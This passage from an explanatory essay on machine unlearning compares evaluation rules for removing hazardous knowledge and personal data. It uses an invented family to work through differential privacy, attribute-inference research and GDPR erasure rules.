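### What developers count as dangerous

Developers have described their danger thresholds in terms of the help a model could give. O'Brien and colleagues quote three examples from 2025. Anthropic wrote that it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had "the ability to significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in making or obtaining weapons of mass destruction. Google DeepMind expected that later versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro might reach the company's critical capability level, which O'Brien and colleagues explain as giving harmful help to novices. As a precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry.

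None of these statements distinguishes memorized knowledge from inferred knowledge. A developer who applied Anthropic's wording to an unlearned model would have to count a dangerous answer as a failure even if a never-trained model could have worked it out. Anthropic's wording also puts the burden of proof on the developer. If a trial is too small to show whether the model helps, the developer cannot rule out that it does, so an inconclusive result should not count as a pass.

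### When the rules agree and when they conflict

The choice of rule matters least when a filtered model scores close to chance, as the strongly filtered model did when it could not see the options. An unlearned model that scores 26% on the same test passes under either of the first two rules. If it also needs as much further training as the filtered model to regain the knowledge, the rule based on retraining gives no reason to treat the two models differently. The developer would still need evidence of how much help the model adds, because WMDP covers only harmless proxies and the model may reason well about information that a user supplies.

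The rules can also conflict when the filtered model is near chance. Suppose an unlearned model scores 25%, but brief further training on harmless text takes it to 40%, while a filtered model with the same training stays at 25%. The unlearned model would pass on its first score, but someone with access to the weights could restore the knowledge with very little effort. The results for circuit breaking in *Deep Ignorance* followed this pattern.

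Parity and the chance-level rule conflict most when the filtered model can infer a lot. If a much stronger filtered model scored 70% on questions without shortcuts when it had time to reason, and an unlearned model scored 71%, the unlearning method would have worked almost perfectly by parity but failed badly by the chance-level rule. The developer could satisfy the chance-level rule only by removing much of the science from which the model infers the answers. If those answers would substantially help a novice cause harm, the model is too dangerous to release without other protection, however well the unlearning worked.

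An inferable hazardous fact can count as a failure of the safeguard without being a failure of the unlearning method. A developer who plans to publish the weights cannot rely on output filters, so they may have to remove some ordinary science too or keep the weights private.

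## Setting a recovery threshold for personal data

People who ask for their personal data to be deleted often don't say why. They may object to a company using their records, or they may want to keep strangers from learning something about them. The recovery threshold depends on which reason applies.

Suppose Lena Varga, the daughter in the invented family, asks the developer to remove every document that states her work email address, her diabetes or her mother's name. The developer does this perfectly by training a new model without them, but the new model can still produce all three facts.

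Lena's employer forms every email address from a first name, a dot and a surname. The retain set contains the addresses of dozens of her colleagues, so the model can work out hers from her name. When a user gives the model Lena's age, weight and family medical history and asks which chronic illness she is most likely to have, it names type 2 diabetes because that is common among people who fit the description. It deduces her mother's name, as before, from the documents about her brother Ivo.

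The answers depend on other people's data to very different degrees. If one colleague withdrew his address, the other addresses would still show the pattern, and no single patient's record has much effect on medical statistics. But the deduction about Lena's mother would fail without a few documents about Ivo.

### The argument from differential privacy

Differential privacy, the source of the (ε, δ) definition of unlearning, supports allowing all three answers. Frank McSherry, one of its inventors, explained why in August 2016, in a blog post and in comments under the article *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data* by Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal. He distinguishes "your secrets" from "secrets about you". If a study would show that smoking damages health with or without a particular smoker's data, he doubts that the finding violates her privacy, even though it reveals something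 about her. Differential privacy guarantees that nothing bad happens to her as a result of taking part, but people may still learn secrets about her, because others may already have revealed enough to work them out.

*Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues, 2021) makes the same argument about the 2020 United States census. It responds to a working paper by Kenny and colleagues, who had predicted the ethnicity of about 5.8 million North Carolina voters from their surnames and where they lived. The predictions were about as accurate with differentially private census data as with data from the older, weaker system, and Kenny and colleagues concluded that the new system might not protect everyone's privacy.

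Bun and colleagues reply that the system worked as intended. The predictor captures how names, places and ethnicity are correlated across the population. If a woman moves to another neighbourhood, the prediction about her can change, although her ethnicity has not. They compare this with concluding that a 40-year-old smoker has a raised risk of cancer. They write that to call that conclusion a breach of the smoker's privacy would be "to define science to be a privacy attack".

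This argument applies well to Lena's diabetes, since the model would predict the same for anyone of her age, weight and family history. It also applies to her email address, which the model could infer from her colleagues' addresses because they all follow a format her employer chose.

Her mother's name is harder to defend in this way. Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal study people whose data are connected, such as friends and relatives. Using records from Gowalla, a location-sharing service, they showed that an attacker could infer a user's location from differentially private answers by exploiting her social ties. In the comments, Mittal adds that removing his genetic data from a database may not protect him if a close relative's data remain there. He thinks such connections are the norm in social, communication and genetic data.

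McSherry accepts this, but questions whether anyone has the right to suppress a relative's genetic data to protect their own. In his view, a person's genome is in a real sense not that person's secret. The same could be said of Ivo's family records. Still, the comparison with smoking no longer helps, because the model infers Mara's name from a few statements about identifiable people, and the result is not a scientific finding about the population. The remaining argument is that Ivo has a right to share those statements, but that right would not make the disclosure harmless to Lena.

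### What a guarantee of ε = 0.5 permits

An approximate unlearning method may leave the model somewhat more likely to reveal a fact than a never-trained model would be. To measure the difference, let q be the probability that a never-trained model names Lena's illness when a user asks, and let p be the same probability for the unlearned model. Both are averages over the randomness in training and in generating the answer.

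With δ = 0, the (ε, δ) definition limits p in two ways. Applied to the event that the model names the illness, it gives

p ≤ e^ε × q.

Applied to the event that the model does not name it, the definition gives 1 − q ≤ e^ε × (1 − p), which we can rearrange as

p ≤ 1 − (1 − q) ÷ e^ε.

Both conditions must hold, so the lower of the two limits applies. For ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65. If the never-trained model names the diagnosis 40% of the time, the limits are 66% and 64%, so the unlearned model may name it up to about 64% of the time. If the never-trained model names it 0.1% of the time, the limits are 0.165% and 39%, so the unlearned model may name it up to about 0.165% of the time.

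The same ε therefore allows 24 extra percentage points for a diagnosis that is easy to guess, but less than a tenth of a point for one that almost nobody would guess. This makes some sense for privacy, because if a never-trained model hardly ever produces a fact, the deleted record is probably the only way to learn it.

A user cannot get around the limit by asking repeatedly, because the inequalities also apply to the event "names the illness at least once in 1,000 attempts". If a never-trained model has an independent 0.1% chance of naming the illness on each attempt, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once, and an unlearned model may have at most a 78% chance. These figures can overstate what the user learns, because a user who gets the right diagnosis once among 999 other answers cannot tell that it is right.

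The guarantee sets a lower limit as well as an upper one, so if a never-trained model names the diagnosis 40% of the time, an unlearned model must name it at least 24% of the time. A developer who trained the model never to mention Lena's illness would violate the guarantee. Even with ε = 0, the model would still name the illness 40% of the time.

### Personal details that people never stated

Many people would say that the guarantee protects the wrong thing, because the harm comes from the inference itself. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who complains online about a nasty intersection where he always gets stuck "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, which is particularly known for hook turns.

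To measure how well models can do this, the researchers collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit profiles. They labelled each profile by hand with whatever they could establish about the writer's age, sex, location, income, education, occupation, relationship status and place of birth. They gave the comments to nine language models and asked for the same details. GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5% of the labels the researchers were reasonably sure of, and one of its first three guesses was right for 95.2%. A check for memorized text found only a few common quotations and web links, so the models were almost certainly inferring the answers.

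"Right" here means that the model agreed with the human labellers, who never asked the writers. The labellers had more information than the model, since they could see which forum each comment came from and search the internet for the harder cases. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, points out that people can make these inferences too, and that language models only speed them up. But Staab and colleagues estimate that the models needed about one hundredth of the money and one 240th of the time that people did. A stalker could always spend an evening studying one woman's posts, but profiling everyone on a forum used to be impractical.

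Removing the explicit statements only partly helped. After the researchers ran the comments through a commercial tool that blanks out places, ages, names, organisations and similar details, GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%. Where the writer had more or less stated the detail outright, overall accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9%. At the difficulty level where labellers had to reason hardest without looking anything up, it fell only from 77.9% to 64.2%.

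All this evidence was in the prompt, however, so unlearning could not have prevented these inferences. Developers would have to train their models to refuse such requests, and in 2023 they hardly did. Meta's models refused none of the requests, Anthropic's refused 2.8%, and Google's refused 10.7%. Google's models probably refused some requests because of other sensitive content in the comments.

GPT-4 is now an old model, and its successors very likely do better. In 2023 tests of the Llama 2 family, accuracy rose from 51% for the 7-billion-parameter model to 66% for the 70-billion-parameter model. Newer systems also have more sources of information. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) cites work showing that AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, can reveal private details through their stored memory of earlier conversations and through skills they learned from those conversations.

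### What someone could guess without the model

Whether an inference should count against a model depends partly on what the user could have worked out without it. Statisticians have long used imputation, which estimates a missing survey answer from the person's other answers. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) uses imputation as a baseline for attacks that try to extract a sensitive detail about a person from a model trained on their record.

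In one experiment, they trained models on Texas hospital records. An attacker who knew everything about 10,000 patients except their ethnicity had to pick the 100 most likely to be Hispanic. About 28% of the patients were Hispanic, so random picks would be right about 28% of the time. The attacker also had some complete records of other patients and could use them to learn how ethnicity relates to the other information. The table shows the share of the 100 picks that were right.

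| What the attacker used | 5,000 other records | 500 other records | 50 other records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation alone | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Imputation and the model's outputs | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| Imputation and the model's internal activity | 64% | 51% | 50% |

An attacker with 5,000 records gained almost nothing from the model. For an attacker with only 50, access to the model's internal activity raised the share of correct picks from 24% to 50%. The model provided knowledge about the population that this attacker would otherwise have needed more records to get.

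Jayaraman and Evans then tested the effect of deletion. On average, the attack on the model's internals identified with high confidence about 39 Hispanic patients whom imputation had classed as unlikely to be Hispanic. It also wrongly flagged about 37 other patients. The researchers removed the 39 records and retrained the model from scratch, which is perfect unlearning by the never-trained standard. About 23 of the 39 patients were still exposed, and about 11 others were newly exposed. Training with differential privacy did not help either. With ε = 1, the attack was correct about 49% of the time for patients in the training data and 48% for patients outside it.

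These were small models of tabular data, so the numbers do not carry over to language models. But the experiment is direct evidence that a person can have her record removed completely and remain as exposed as before. Jayaraman and Evans think such inferences can be harmful. Releasing the model adds no risk if the statistics are already public, but if they come from private hospital records, the model can expose someone who was never a patient there. They note that the person harmed has no reason to care which kind of inference it was, though she does need to know whether withholding her data would have helped.

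In Lena's case, a developer should ask where the model's statistics about diabetes came from. A user learns nothing new if the model repeats published rates by age and weight, but does learn something new if the model picked up a much more precise pattern from confidential records, even if Lena's own record was never among them.

### Remembering an email address or completing it

When a model correctly produces someone's email address, researchers have often treated this as proof of memorization. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that most such results come from clues in the prompt. They tested three multilingual models with public training data, ranging from 560 million to 13 billion parameters, on names, email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages.

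They measured how much of the answer a prompt gives away by taking the longest run of characters that the prompt and the answer share, and dividing its length by the length of the answer. If the prompt contains the fax number 020 7946 0152 and the answer is the phone number 020 7946 0151, the two share the first ten of eleven digits, so the overlap is 0.91. (The researchers adjust the formula slightly for each type of data.)

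The largest model reproduced 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers when prompted with the 100 tokens that preceded each one in its training data. The overlap between the prompt and the correct answer averaged 0.90 for the email addresses it got right and 0.50 for the rest. For phone numbers the averages were 0.85 and 0.18, and many of the correct ones followed a fax number or an extension that differed by a digit or two. Among prompts with an overlap below 0.5, the success rate for email addresses was close to zero.

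When given a person's name without the original text, the largest model produced the right email address for 0.06% of prompts. It could do this by combining names with common address patterns, whether or not the address had been in its training data. The models also produced very few real addresses or phone numbers when asked to list them without any clues.

However, a high overlap does not prove that the model inferred the answer. Lena's address resembles her name whether the model remembers it or infers it, so a test that discards every prompt with a strong clue also misses any such addresses the model memorized. Distinguishing memory from inference requires matched controls, such as colleagues with the same address format whose addresses the model never saw. The models Luo and colleagues tested were also small by today's standards, and earlier studies they cite found that larger models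 memorize more. Their results are a good reason to distrust old counts of leaked addresses, but weak evidence that current models leak almost none.

A phone number, or an address with random digits, is a much better test of unlearning than an address anyone could guess.

### What European law covers

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about people, whatever its source. Article 4 defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A company that infers Lena's diabetes from her shopping and writes it in her file therefore holds personal data about her, although she never told anyone. In a 2022 judgment on a Lithuanian transparency law, the Court of Justice of the European Union went further, holding that publishing the name of an official's spouse or partner can indirectly reveal the official's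 sexual orientation, and that the stricter rules for sensitive data then apply.

The right to erasure in Article 17 applies on certain grounds, such as when a person has withdrawn her consent or the company used her data unlawfully. It also covers data about her that others supplied. A document that identifies Ivo and Lena as siblings concerns them both, so Lena may have a claim to its removal, subject to the exceptions and to Ivo's interests. Her claim is much weaker for a document that names only Ivo and his mother, and weaker still for medical statistics.

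Bogen and colleagues think it would be extreme to read Article 17 as requiring a whole model to be deleted because one person asked, since the model also learned from thousands of other people. They add that a request to delete training data may be unrelated to preventing the model from producing similar information.

Article 5 also requires personal data to be accurate, and companies must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. If 40% of the people who fit Lena's description have diabetes, a model that attributes it to all of them is wrong about the other 60%. Recovery thresholds count only correct answers, so they don't protect those people, though a false diagnosis could hurt them as much as a true one.

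In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, issued Opinion 28/2024 on when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous and therefore falls outside the GDPR. For a model to qualify, the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood that someone could obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not. The assessment must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

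This test depends on the chance of obtaining the information, regardless of whether a never-trained model would have revealed the same thing, and it sets no percentage. But it covers only people whose data the developer used for training, so a model's guess about anyone else seems to fall outside it. Lena is covered as long as the documents about Ivo mention her. If a user could get her mother's name from the model most of the time, the developer would have trouble calling it anonymous, however well the model had unlearned the documents she listed.

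If the model fails that test, the GDPR still applies to it, and the developer has to show that keeping and using it is lawful. Failing does not mean that the developer has ignored her request. The opinion does not settle whether Article 17 also requires the developer to stop the model from inferring her mother's name.

### Comparing two rules

A developer could limit how far the unlearned model's chance of disclosing a fact correctly exceeds a never-trained model's, or cap that chance whatever the source of the disclosure. The table applies both rules to Lena's facts, with ε = 0.5 for the excess rule and a cap of 10%. The figures for how often each model gives the right answer are invented. The table also includes a second version of the email address, in which her employer puts two random digits after each surname.

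| Fact about Lena | Never-trained model | Unlearned model | Most that ε = 0.5 allows | Excess rule | 10% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address that follows the pattern | 90% | 91% | 94% | Passes | Fails |
| Email address with two random digits | 1% | 8% | 1.6% | Fails | Passes |
| Diabetes, from statistics | 40% | 45% | 64% | Passes | Fails |
| Mother's name, from documents about Ivo | 60% | 62% | 76% | Passes | Fails |

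The cap can miss a failure to unlearn the address with random digits. A never-trained model has to guess the digits and is right about 1% of the time. An unlearned model that is right about 8% of the time almost certainly still holds a trace of the deleted documents, which is what Lena asked the developer to remove. A cap low enough to catch this, such as 2%, would be even harder to meet for the other facts.

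The cap gives a poor result for the predictable address. To pass, the model would have to lose a naming pattern that dozens of colleagues' addresses reveal, or refuse to apply it. Neither would protect Lena much. Anyone who has one colleague's address can work out hers by hand, so the model adds nothing by the standard of imputation.

In the diabetes case, whether the model should answer depends on who is asking and why. A doctor who describes a patient and asks for likely illnesses needs the model to name diabetes, and a cap that prevented this would do far more harm than good. An employer who asks the same about a named applicant should not get an answer, whether or not the guess is correct. A filter that refused only when the guess was correct would reveal the diagnosis by refusing. The developer would do better to refuse all requests to guess the health of a named private individual,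 which protects people with and without the illness and requires no list of who has it.

Lena's mother's name is the hardest case. Under the excess rule, Ivo's documents stay in the training data, as he chose, but a stranger can still use the model to learn the name, which some banks ask for as a security question. The cap would protect Lena, but the model would lose true statements about other people. Neither the argument from science nor the GDPR, which protects both siblings, settles this. If the harm is serious, the developer could ask Ivo whether he minds losing the document, which is more practical for one family than for a million requests.

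The two rules can also be impossible to satisfy at once. With ε = 0.5, a model that meets the guarantee must give the right answer at least 61% as often as a never-trained model. If the never-trained model is right more than about 16.5% of the time, the unlearned model cannot stay under a 10% cap without violating the guarantee. This applies to every fact in the table except the address with random digits.

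A developer who runs the model on its own servers can avoid the conflict by applying the excess rule to the weights and the cap to the answers that reach users after filtering. The excess rule then shows whether the developer has removed Lena's data, and the cap needs to cover only facts whose disclosure would do real harm. If people can download the weights, they can leave out the filter, so the developer has to decide which promise to make. Promising "We have removed the influence of your records" requires meeting only the excess rule, while promising "Nobody can learn this from our model" requires meeting the cap. If a fact follows from other people's data, the developer can keep the second promise only by deleting some of that data too.
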